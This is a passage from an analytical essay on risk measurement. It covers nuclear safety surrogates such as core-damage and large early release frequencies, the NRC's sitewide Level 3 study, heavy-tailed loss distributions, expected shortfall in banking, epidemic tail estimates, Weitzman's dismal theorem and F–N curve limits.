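| Fails early | Towards the city | 4 | 1,000 | $35 billion |

These rows are risk triplets. The expected loss from the sequence is about 0.00013 deaths and $1,700 a year, and the conditional expected loss, given core damage, is about 67 deaths and $860 million. More than half of the expected deaths come from late failures with the wind towards the city, which make up 14% of the accidents. If the city's population doubled, that row's death toll would roughly double, but the core-damage frequency would not change.

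Estimating deaths from radiation doses is probably the most disputed step. Analysts usually assume that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses, so they calculate some deaths when a million people each receive a tiny dose. Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, use this assumption for a real US plant but don't expect the extra cancers to be statistically detectable. They also tried a model that disregards small doses, which suggested that the cancer risk could be much lower.

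### Why regulators usually stop before Level 3

The NRC's 1986 safety goals come with two numerical objectives. The first is that an average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, or 5 in 10 million a year. The second is that a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to nearby people's risk of cancer death from all other causes, or 2 in a million a year. Both limits come from a comparison with everyday dangers and don't depend on any particular study of reactor accidents.

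Only a Level 3 assessment can show whether a plant meets the NRC's safety goals. In most decisions, however, NRC staff use two frequencies from Levels 1 and 2. One is the core-damage frequency, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year. The other is the *large early release frequency*, which counts large releases that occur before people nearby have had time to evacuate and has a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year. Neither requires a weather record or a population map, so both are easier to calculate and to compare between plants.

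Both are probabilities, and the NRC treats them as surrogates for the health objectives. The argument for the cancer objective goes as follows. Let *f* be the core-damage frequency and *c* the chance that an average neighbour dies of cancer because of the accident, given core damage. The plant meets the objective if

*f* × *c* ≤ 0.000002 per year

When *f* is at its benchmark of 0.0001, this holds if *c* is at most 2%. By the same reasoning, a plant at the benchmark for large early releases meets the prompt-death objective if such a release has at most a 5% chance of killing an average neighbour. These surrogate frequencies are probability-only metrics, but they can't stand in for the objectives until someone has estimated the conditional risks with a consequence analysis.

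Sancaktar and colleagues' results can be used to check whether the link holds. They studied one reactor at a two-reactor site as it was in 2012, while it was generating power.

| Measure, per year | Result | Benchmark or objective |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 0.00015 | 0.0001 |
| Large early release | 0.0000019 | 0.00001 |
| Prompt death of an average neighbour | less than 1 in a trillion | 5 in 10 million |
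| Cancer death of an average neighbour | 6.5 in 100 million | 2 in a million |

Dividing the cancer risk by the core-damage frequency gives a *c* of about 0.04%, far below the 2% needed for the argument. The reactor missed the core-damage benchmark by half but still met the cancer objective by a factor of 30. At this site, the surrogates were stricter than the goals they stand for, which is the direction of error a regulator would want. Sancaktar and colleagues attribute the low prompt-death figure mainly to warning times long enough for people to evacuate.

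### What the surrogates leave out

The early-release surrogate covers only the roughly 1% of core-damage accidents at this plant that would lead to a large early release. In 60 to 90%, depending on the cause, the containment would fail later. A large late release would cause no prompt deaths, because people would have left, but it could cause cancers and contaminate land. For existing plants like this one, the NRC's staff have no benchmark for the total frequency of large releases, early and late. The core-damage frequency includes the accidents that cause these releases, but it does not distinguish an accident that contaminates a county from one that the containment holds.

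Even the health objectives depend only weakly on the size of a release. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) calculated the consequences of several releases from the same site. An early containment failure would release about 17 times as much radioactive caesium as a late one, but a neighbour's risk of fatal cancer would be only about 40% higher, at roughly 9 in 10,000 instead of 6 in 10,000. The cost within 50 miles would be about 19 times as high, at $15 billion instead of $0.8 billion.

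The difference arises because the authorities would move people off the most contaminated land and keep them away until it was cleaner. This limits each person's dose but costs a great deal. Much of the harm from a larger release would therefore be lost homes and farmland, which neither the health objectives nor the surrogates include.

The NRC has long known about this gap. In 1980 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the agency's work, drafted a first set of trial safety goals. The committee discussed the loss of an important aquifer or of rich farmland but proposed no goal for either, because it had no sound basis for a limit. Twenty years later, NRC staff suggested adding to the policy that "there be no adverse impact on the environment". The commissioners refused, and promised instead to consider the need to minimise environmental harm when making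 decisions.

Analysts estimate economic losses within 50 miles when the NRC weighs the costs and benefits of a new requirement. The generic impact statement at issue in *Beyond Nuclear* also covered the consequences of severe accidents. It would therefore be unfair to say that the NRC ignores contaminated land. But the surrogates don't capture the whole risk, since a plant could meet both benchmarks comfortably and still pose a serious economic threat to its region.

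The two health objectives also don't account for the number of people at risk. They concern an average individual, so a plant beside a large city can meet them as easily as one in a desert. The 1980 committee had also proposed limits on total deaths. It noted that pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and suggested that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. It also wanted to give extra weight to accidents with many early deaths. The objectives that NRC staff use today include neither proposal.

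### The NRC's study of a whole site

Engineers usually assess one reactor at a time, but in 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. That September the NRC's commissioners told their staff to carry out a Level 3 assessment of an entire site, the agency's first new Level 3 work since a 1990 study of five plants.

The site has two nearly identical pressurised-water reactors, two connected spent-fuel pools and a store of spent fuel in dry casks. The staff considered fires, floods, earthquakes, high winds and failures inside the plant, but left out sabotage and terrorism. They considered only internal failures for reactors during shutdown. In May 2026 the NRC issued a draft summary that completed the project, after 21 earlier draft reports, according to NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026).

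The first two columns of figures below come from *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The last column, the conditional expected loss, is the second divided by the first.

| Source of the release | Releases per million years | Expected cost per year | Average cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, generating power, all hazards | 160 | $230,000 | $1.4 billion |
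| One reactor, shut down, internal failures only | 47 | $150,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Spent-fuel pools | 0.58 | $8,400 | $14 billion |
| Both reactors, one class of strong earthquake | 2.5 | $9,600 | $3.9 billion |
| Both reactors and the pools, same class of earthquake | 0.031 | $590 | $19 billion |

The costs are in 2015 dollars and cover the area within 50 miles. They don't account for the portable pumps and generators that US plants have added since 2012, which would reduce the reactor figures. The rows cover different sets of causes, so they can't be added to get a total. The staff said they didn't calculate one because they lacked some of the inputs and would learn little beyond what they knew from studying each source separately.

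Someone who saw only the frequencies would worry about the reactors and overlook the pools. The expected costs also rank the reactors first. But an average release from the pools would cost about ten times as much as one from a reactor generating power. In 2012, the D.C. Circuit found that the NRC's analysis of pool fires lacked this information.

The shutdown figures have changed a lot. In the August 2025 draft, the release frequency for a shut-down reactor was 12 per million years, about a quarter of the latest figure, and the expected cost was $72,000. A reactor generating power has an expected cost of $80,000 a year, counting only internal failures and floods. A plant may therefore be riskier when shut down than in ordinary operation, at least for accidents that start inside it. The difference between drafts also shows how unsettled such estimates can be, even after more than a decade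 of work.

According to the 2025 report by Cooper and colleagues, damage to both reactor cores is only about 10% as frequent as damage to one, because the two reactors share little equipment. In the strongest earthquakes, however, the figure rises to between 90 and 100%.

Adding the separate results for two reactors gives a figure for cancer deaths in a double accident that is about right or too high. This method is less reliable for prompt deaths, because radiation kills quickly only above a certain dose. When both reactors had the same slow-developing release through a ruptured steam-generator tube, a close neighbour's risk of prompt death was 16 times the sum of the two separate risks. When the second reactor had a different, faster accident, the risk often fell to zero. Officials would then declare an emergency after 3 or 8 hours, depending on the faster accident, instead of 47, and people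 would leave before the worst of the radiation arrived. All these risks are tiny (the highest with a normal evacuation is about 8 in a million, given that the double accident happens), but nobody could have inferred the pattern from a core-damage frequency.

Cooper and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for sites with many reactors, as in some advanced designs. Several releases, each too small to need an emergency response, could together require one.

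The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents US plant owners, argues in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report* (2026) that the study confirms large safety margins and gives no reason to require full Level 3 assessments of existing plants. Before requiring them, it wants the NRC to identify a specific regulatory purpose and show that the benefits would justify the expense.

This is reasonable to the extent that a few good studies can supply the conditional risks for other plants. But the NRC has studied only one site, which has two reactors of the same type in large containments. Many US reactors have much smaller containments, and some have far more people living nearby. One would want at least a rough consequence analysis for each main type of plant and site before relying on the same surrogates there.

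### Rules that start with the harm

Chemical industry regulators have often asked about consequences first. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it required plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to assess the effects of an accidental release, including a worst case. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) implemented this requirement through its Risk Management Program.

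The operator assumes that the largest single vessel or pipe fails and, if it holds a toxic gas, that all of it escapes within ten minutes. The operator also assumes that the air is nearly still, so the gas stays concentrated. The operator then calculates how far the cloud would travel before it became too thin to do serious harm, draws a circle of that radius around the plant, and estimates how many people live inside it, without having to estimate the probability of the accident.

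The circle bounds the area at risk, but it does not forecast deaths, because the wind would carry the gas in only one direction. A fire service can use it to decide which streets to plan for. It is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the circle is the same whether the operator expects such a release once in a hundred years or once in a million. The EPA partly makes up for this by also asking most operators for a more likely scenario and a record of their accidents over the past five years.

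The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 requires operators of the sites with the largest stocks of dangerous substances to write a safety report. The report must describe how major accidents could happen and give either their probability or the conditions under which they would occur. It must also assess the extent and severity of the consequences, with maps or equivalent descriptions of the areas likely to be affected. A report could satisfy this wording without a numerical probability, but not without an assessment of consequences. The directive doesn't prescribe a unit for severity, such as deaths. It also requires authorities to identify neighbouring sites where an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious.

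The US launch rule limits expected casualties and, as one way of guarding against rare disasters, *conditional* expected casualties, meaning those expected if a failure occurs. Making the rocket more reliable helps meet only the first limit. To meet the second, an operator has to make a failure less harmful, for example by choosing a route over empty ocean. The 1980 committee proposed a similar limit for reactors, on the chance of a large release if the fuel melted, because it doubted that anyone could prove melting to be much rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year.

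At the NRC's site, a regulator who looked only at expected cost would start with the reactors, each of which has an expected cost of $230,000 a year. If the regulator instead limited the average cost per release, the pools would come first.

### When a probability is enough

Probability-only metrics such as the NRC's surrogates can be defensible when someone has already calculated the accident's consequences and the result still applies to the plant in question. An engineer deciding whether a pump needs replacing can then use the change in core-damage frequency without rerunning the evacuation model, since a new pump rarely affects the local population or wind patterns.

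An accident's probability can stop being a reliable guide to its expected damage even if the probability doesn't change. For example, a housing estate may go up beside the plant, or a bridge on the evacuation route may close. Engineers may also apply a familiar benchmark to a different kind of accident. If a regulator applied a frequency limit chosen for reactors to this site's spent-fuel pools, the limit would allow about ten times as much expected damage as it does for reactors, because each release would do about ten times as much damage.

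A company or agency that reports only a probability should be able to cite the consequence analysis behind it and explain why that analysis still applies. The NRC can do this for prompt deaths and cancers near its reference plant, but not for contaminated land, because a core-damage frequency doesn't distinguish a $30 million accident from a $15 billion one.

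## How much does a probability reveal when the largest losses dominate?

The harm from a reactor accident is roughly bounded, because a reactor holds only so much caesium and only so many people live downwind. An epidemic's only comparable limit is the whole population. Most epidemics kill relatively few people, and a handful account for most of the deaths. Such losses have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large ones are common enough to make up much of the average. When the tail is heavy, knowing the probability of passing a threshold is very little help in estimating how much harm to expect.

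### One probability, several averages

The simplest heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who studied the ownership of land. Suppose a disaster has killed more than *u* people. The probability that it has killed more than some larger number *x* is then

P(X > x, given X > u) = (u/x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly the probability falls. If α is 1, a death toll ten times as large is a tenth as likely. If α is 3, it is a thousandth as likely. Adding up the probabilities for every death beyond *u* gives the average toll of a disaster that passes the threshold:

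u + ∫ (u/x)^α dx = αu/(α − 1), with the integral running from u to infinity and α above 1

Suppose a report puts the annual chance of a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people at 1 in 10,000, and the figure is exactly right.

| α | Average deaths, given more than 1,000 | Expected deaths per year from such disasters | Chance that such a disaster kills more than 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
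| 1.5 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 1.1 | about 1 in 160 |

The expected loss in the last row is more than seven times that in the first, and nothing in the report would distinguish the two cases. A different threshold wouldn't help, because the averages would stay in the same proportions. At 50 deaths, a figure some AI laws use, they are 75, 150 and 550.

Knowing the probability of exceeding a second, higher threshold would help a good deal. The chance of more than 10,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million a year if α is 3, but about 1 in 126,000 if α is 1.1. If the tail is Pareto, the probabilities at two thresholds are enough to work out α. But the second probability concerns an even rarer event, so the evidence for it is usually worse.

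Small errors in α also matter more as α approaches 1. Suppose an analyst thinks that 1.2 and 1.8 are equally likely. The average toll of events that exceed 1,000 deaths is 6,000 if α is 1.2 and 2,250 if it is 1.8, so the analyst should expect 4,125. Using the midpoint of 1.5 would give only 3,000. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows that uncertainty about α raises the expected loss for Pareto tails in general.

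When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. Real death tolls can't exceed the population, so the real average is finite, but it depends heavily on how many people the disaster can reach. This example uses α = 0.5 and counts any toll above that limit as the limit itself. If the disaster can reach only a city of 1 million people, the average toll among disasters that kill more than 1,000 is about 62,000. If it can reach all 8 billion people in the world, that average is about 5.7 million.

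### Why bank regulators changed their measure

Banks faced the same problem when, for years, they summarised their trading risk by *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%, over a given period. Like a threshold probability, value at risk describes one point on the exceedance curve, but it gives the loss for a chosen probability instead of the probability of exceeding a chosen loss.

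*Expected shortfall* is a conditional expected loss, the average of the losses that exceed the value at risk. Suppose two portfolios each lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. On those bad days, portfolio A always loses $12 million, while portfolio B loses $12 million nine times out of ten and $500 million the tenth. Both have a value at risk of $10 million, but the expected shortfall is $12 million for A and 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 500 = $60.8 million for B.

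Value at risk can also make two risks look safer when measured separately than when combined. Suppose each of two unrelated loans has a 0.7% chance of losing $100 million. At the 1% level, each has a value at risk of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.4%, so the pair has a value at risk of $100 million. Expected shortfall doesn't have this problem. It is $70 million for each loan and about $100 million for the pair, which is less than the $140 million sum. A safety regulator who assessed a hundred plants one at a time and dismissed every accident below some probability would make the same mistake, because an accident somewhere among the hundred can be much more likely than an accident at any one plant.

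In January 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules for banks' own models of market risk, seeking "prudent capture of 'tail risk'". According to *Revised market risk framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, the old rules had left banks with too little capital against trading losses before the 2008 financial crisis. The committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which replaced the 2016 version, kept expected shortfall.

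Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk. *In-depth introduction*, an explainer on the trade website Risk.net, notes that regulators proposed to keep testing banks' models against value at risk even as they stopped using it to set capital, which struck some people as odd. They probably kept it because a supervisor can test a 1% value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceeded it, which should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Testing expected shortfall means averaging those two or three losses. Portfolio B would have no $500 million loss in about 78% of years, and in those years its record would look just like A's.

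A severity estimate can also go wrong if it ignores the conditions under which the loss would occur. Taleb criticises financial regulators for calculating the cost of a default from the *average* value of the collateral, even though collateral is often worth far less when borrowers default. After the wave of foreclosures in 2007, he writes, most collateral fell to about a third of its expected value. Similarly, someone estimating deaths in a severe epidemic shouldn't assume that hospitals will have as much room as usual.

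### Forecasts and exposures

Taleb, a former options trader, concludes more broadly from this mathematics that a yes-or-no forecast concerns only whether an event will happen, while a person exposed to the event also cares how large it is. He tells of a trader who predicted that the market would rise but bet on a fall. The trader was consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, it will probably rise, but its expected change is a loss of 2.3%.

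According to Taleb, people often multiply the threshold by the probability of passing it when they need the expected loss beyond the threshold. The two are almost the same for a thin-tailed quantity such as adult height, which follows a bell curve. At a threshold that a bell curve passes once in a thousand cases, the expected loss is only about 8% higher than the product. For a Pareto tail with α = 1.1, it is 11 times the product, however extreme the threshold. Taleb therefore thinks that there is no "typical" collapse or disaster under a heavy tail, and that a forecast of "a disaster" is too vague to act on.

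He also uses the point to challenge the well-known psychological finding that people overestimate the probability of rare dangers such as floods or botulism. People asked about such dangers may partly be reporting how severe the dangers are. Someone can overestimate the probability of a flood and still underestimate the expected damage.

The probability of passing a threshold can fall while the expected harm beyond it rises. Taleb shows this with a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Suppose a type of disaster kills 1,000 people on average. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, the chance of more than 1,000 deaths is 31%, and disasters that pass 1,000 kill about 2,200 people on average. If the standard deviation is 3 and the overall average stays the same, the chance drops to 7%, but the average for disasters that pass 1,000 rises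 to about 14,000. In a report that gave only the probability of passing 1,000 deaths, this change would look like an improvement.

Taleb accepts that a probability is enough when the outcome has only two values, such as the result of a referendum or whether a single patient survives. He is too dismissive of combining several yes-or-no forecasts for open-ended losses. Planners could use forecasts for a few well-chosen thresholds to decide whether to prepare for thousands of deaths or millions. Taleb says it would take an infinite series of such forecasts to reproduce an open-ended loss, which is true of an exact match, but planners rarely need one.

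### Estimating a tail

When losses are heavy-tailed, the average of past losses usually underestimates future ones. If a disaster kills 1 million people about once in 1,000 years, with no deaths in between, the true average is 1,000 deaths a year. About 90% of hundred-year records would contain no such disaster and give an average of zero, while the other 10% would give at least 10,000 a year. These estimates are right on average over many records, but people have only one record, and it will probably lead them to underestimate the losses.

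*Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, deals with this problem by using only the large losses. It rests on the mathematical result that, for a wide class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, whatever the smaller losses look like. An analyst chooses a threshold and fits a curve from this family to the losses above it. The fit produces a scale and a shape parameter, ξ (xi), which for heavy tails equals 1/α. A ξ above 1 therefore means that the fitted curve has no finite average. The threshold has to be high enough for the theory to apply but low enough to leave enough events to fit.

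*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) mentions that the Dutch used extreme value theory to estimate extreme sea levels when building their dykes. That was a favourable case because people can measure the sea every day. For wars and plagues, analysts have to use historical catalogues, which rely on chroniclers' guesses and probably omit many smaller events, and for a new technology they have no catalogue.

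The alternative is simulation, which nuclear engineers use to calculate the consequences of accidents that have never happened. A simulation can produce unprecedented disasters, but only through mechanisms that somebody has programmed. It can also miss rare events by chance. Unless the analyst deliberately oversamples rare conditions, a simulation of 10,000 years has a 99% chance of containing no example of an event that occurs once in a million years. Cirillo and Taleb object to basing precautions on the standard models of how epidemics spread, because modest uncertainty about the inputs compounds into enormous uncertainty about the number of deaths.

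### Two and a half thousand years of epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb applied extreme value theory to 72 epidemics between 429 BC and April 2020, leaving out any with fewer than about 1,000 deaths. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of all the deaths, and the four largest epidemics for 82%. If epidemics had a finite average toll, the largest one's share of all deaths would eventually shrink towards zero as the catalogue grew, but it shows no sign of doing so over these 72 events.

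No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb set a limit of 7.7 billion, the world's population at the time. They transformed the data with a function that hardly changes tolls far below the limit but stretches those near it towards infinity. This let them fit a curve with no upper limit and convert the result back into a finite one. They estimated ξ = 1.62, equivalent to an α of about 0.62, from the 25 epidemics that killed about 200,000 people or more. They put the average toll of these large epidemics at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. For all epidemics, their estimate was 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the record.

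Cirillo and Taleb tested the result by changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and by dropping up to seven epidemics at a time, repeating each test 10,000 times. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 throughout the first test, and the second also supported a value above 1. A 20% error is modest for these data, though, since their table gives a range of 17 million to 100 million deaths for the Spanish flu. They report that their conclusions also hold if they use the lowest or the highest estimate for every event. The larger uncertainty comes from having so few large epidemics. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so ξ could quite possibly be below 1, which would make the average finite. They acknowledge this in a footnote.

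Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 events and found that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fits them well. A Pareto tail fitted about as well for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal fitted significantly better when he included smaller ones. The estimated α kept rising as he raised the threshold, whereas with a true Pareto tail it would settle on one value. He also simulated 72 death tolls from a log-normal curve and made Cirillo and Taleb's diagnostic plots for them. The plots looked much the same as those for the real data, even though the simulated tolls came from a curve with a finite average.

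Corral's argument is a good reason not to claim that the tail is Pareto, but it does little to show that the risk is small. His fitted curve, with any toll above 7.7 billion counted as 7.7 billion, averages about 14 million deaths per epidemic, nearly three times the average in the record. That figure is unreliable because the parameters are uncertain, but both curves imply that the historical average understates the expected toll.

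Exponential growth is a plausible mechanism behind such a heavy tail. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb points out that it can give an epidemic's death toll a heavy tail even when the growth rate has a thin one. An outbreak that doubles every week becomes about 1,000 times as large after 10 weeks and about a million times as large after 20. The catalogue can't establish whether the historical α applies to a world with vaccines and air travel. Its entry for Covid-19 gives 133,500 deaths, below the 200,000 threshold, but that pandemic went on to kill millions.

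### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes may have no usable value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much people today should give up to provide one extra, guaranteed unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Consumption means everything people enjoy, minus the damage from climate change, and today's level is set at 1.

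An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman uses a standard formula for this value, C^(−η), where C is future consumption and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and cutting consumption to 1% of today's level makes it 10,000 times as valuable. To answer his question, he averages this value over all possible futures and discounts it for time.

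If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known spread, very bad futures are so unlikely that the average is finite. Economists have used the resulting formula in thousands of papers.

In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. To account for the uncertainty in that estimate, a forecast must average over many bell curves, some much wider than others. The result is Student's *t*, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails. As a fall in the logarithm of consumption gets larger, its probability now shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially.

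With enough data the power might be 10. A fall of 20 is then about 1,000 times less likely than a fall of 10, but an extra unit is about 485 million times as valuable after the larger fall. Each further step into the tail adds more to the average than the one before, so the average is infinite. More data would raise the power, and this growth would then start further into the tail, but no finite amount of data would prevent it.

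Weitzman didn't think society should pay an infinite price. He added a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and linked it to how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If the value placed on survival is 100 times a person's consumption, roughly what studies find for an individual life, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption; if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. The *dismal theorem* states that the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as the value placed on survival does. Weitzman argued that anyone can get a finite answer by cutting off the tail of the probability distribution, but that the answer then depends on a cut-off nobody knows how to choose.

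### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem correct but narrow. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argues that it needs two strong assumptions. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit must grow without limit, and the probability of such low consumption must fall slowly enough, which a heavy tail doesn't guarantee.

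He thinks the first assumption leads to absurd choices. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula without a minimum, society should pay however unlikely the impact is, even at odds of 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. The futures that produce the infinity are also strange. If the logarithm of consumption falls by 10, people are left with less than 0.005% of today's consumption, which nobody could live on.

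Nordhaus then tried to bound the loss with evidence. Weitzman had made a guess, which he called wildly uncertain, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10 °C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. Nordhaus looked at 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide in an Antarctic ice core. Warming releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation between them exaggerates how much warming the gas causes and can serve as an upper limit. He suggested cutting off the distribution of possible warming at about 12 °C, which would rule out an infinite expected loss.

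He also examined falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, occurring in 1.1% of the ten-year periods, but their tail was too thin for the theorem to apply. He calculated that with a Pareto exponent of 3, which is within the range he found, the theorem would require an η of at least 4, higher than economists normally observe. This evidence seems weaker than the ice core, because a country in collapse can still import food and receive aid, while a worldwide catastrophe would leave nobody to send them.

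Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He argued that a limit on temperature doesn't usefully limit the damage, because nobody knows how much harm extreme warming would do. Economists typically extend a curve fitted to the damage from small temperature changes to enormous ones, and curves that match at 2 °C can differ wildly at 10 °C. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same formula for the value of consumption in his own models.

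Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, tested the theorem in three widely used climate-economy models by estimating how heavy the tail of the distribution was for the cost of carbon emissions. Two models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future, and a wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support.

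Nordhaus has the stronger argument on whether the loss is literally infinite. But he distinguishes that case, which he calls strong tail dominance, from weak tail dominance, in which the answer eventually settles but the tail still has a large effect on it. His example is a rule on how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planners might start with the hundred-year earthquake, then consider the thousand-year one, and so on. The safe distance would keep growing forever under strong dominance, while under weak dominance it would settle, but only after the planners had considered earthquakes far rarer than the first.

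Weak dominance is enough to make a threshold probability a poor guide to expected harm, even when the loss has an upper limit. In the Pareto example with α = 0.5, raising that limit from a city's population to the world's multiplied the average loss by about 90 but left the threshold probability unchanged.

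## Is probability multiplied by harm enough?

An analyst who has estimated the probability of a disaster and its harm can multiply them and report a single number, the expected loss. Suppose a ferry service has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a collapse that kills 100,000. The expected loss is one death a year in both cases, so a report that gave only that number would make them look the same.

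These risks would be very different to live with. Over a century, the ferry service would have about ten accidents and kill about 100 passengers, while the dam would have a 99.9% chance of killing nobody and a 0.1% chance of destroying a city.

### The product and its two parts

The case for relying on probability multiplied by harm is that every death counts equally. A passenger who drowns with nine others loses as much as one who drowns with 99,999 others. A regulator who accepts this can compare the risks from ferries, dams and diseases by the same measure and spend money where it will save the most lives on average.

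Some analysts would give extra weight to large accidents by replacing the number of deaths, N, with N^α, where α is above 1. If α is 1.2, the ferry's weighted loss is 0.1 × 10^1.2, or about 1.6 a year, and the dam's is 0.00001 × 100,000^1.2, or 10 a year. A regulator who used these weights would rather make the dam collapse a fifth less likely than prevent every ferry accident. But the work on the dam would save an average of 0.2 lives a year, while preventing the ferry accidents would save one. Giving extra weight to catastrophes therefore leads to more deaths on average, mostly in small accidents.

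The first argument for showing probability and harm separately is that 100,000 deaths at once have different effects from 10,000 accidents with 10 deaths each. A hospital can treat the survivors of a ferry accident, but the dam's collapse might destroy the hospital. A town that loses ten people still has its schools, employers and local government, whereas a ruined city may never recover. The ferry company can also learn from its first accident and prevent some of the later ones, but the dam's engineers would learn from a collapse only after it had destroyed the city.

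The two risks also differ for an insurer. If it paid $1 million for each death, a fair premium would be $1 million a year for either risk, but it would need $10 million to pay a claim for the ferry and $100 billion to pay one for the dam.

An analyst could in principle count all these extra losses as harm and then multiply, but somebody has to put a value on the loss of a city, and a reader who disagrees with that value needs to see what went into it. Probability and harm also point to different precautions. Better lifeboats might halve the deaths in a ferry accident, while the authorities at the dam might do more good by moving people out of the valley. Judge Sofaer made a related complaint in 1982 about a total in which a few grave accidents almost disappeared.

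Readers who are given both the probability and the harm can multiply them in seconds, but they can't recover the two figures from the product alone. Reporting both therefore adds little work and leaves open how much weight to give large accidents.

### Limits on accidents with many deaths

Safety regulators often display both probability and harm on an *F–N curve*, an exceedance curve that shows how often (F) a single accident kills at least a given number of people (N). A regulator can draw a straight line across the graph and object to any site whose curve rises above it.

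Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one point on such a line in 2001. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites, drew a line through that point with a slope of −1, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The Dutch guideline for sites with dangerous substances uses a slope of −2, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

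| Deaths in one accident | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The British line marks where risk becomes intolerable, while the Dutch one is a guide for local decisions, but their slopes still reflect different attitudes to catastrophe. If both lines extended far enough to cover them, the ferry and the dam would each be 100 times above the British line. The ferry would be 10,000 times above the Dutch line, and the dam 100 million times above it.

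A slope of −1 is roughly neutral, because each tenfold increase in accident size adds the same amount to the expected loss. On the British line, that amount is about 0.023 deaths a year. On the Dutch line, each tenfold increase adds a tenth as much as the one before.

HSE has not been entirely consistent about this. In its guidance for chemical inspectors, it calculated both expected deaths and an index that gave extra weight to large accidents, but told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because recent research had questioned such weighting. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, however, it wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable, even if they are very unlikely, because their consequences are "too extreme". To apply that principle, an inspector would need to know how bad the worst accident could be, not just the expected loss. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's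 *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* suggests that finding this out can mean examining events as rare as 1 in a million a year.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, psychologists who studied how people judge risks, argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no function of the number of deaths, whatever its exponent, has enough evidence behind it to serve as a measure of an accident's effect on society. An accident is also a signal of future trouble. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it changed the American nuclear industry because people took it as a warning about other reactors.

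In a similar case, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and the British government responded with a licensing system for adventure activities. Regulators could not have predicted that response from an F–N line. HSE notes that few people had died in adventure activities before, and that Britain normally kept formal licensing for things like explosives factories and nuclear installations.

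This is a good argument against treating a death toll as the whole consequence, but a less persuasive one for leaving the death toll out. Slovic and his colleagues were trying to predict how society would react, and a regulator may reasonably want to save lives that the public isn't worried about. An assessor could report deaths in one column and describe contaminated land, lost institutions or likely shutdowns in others.

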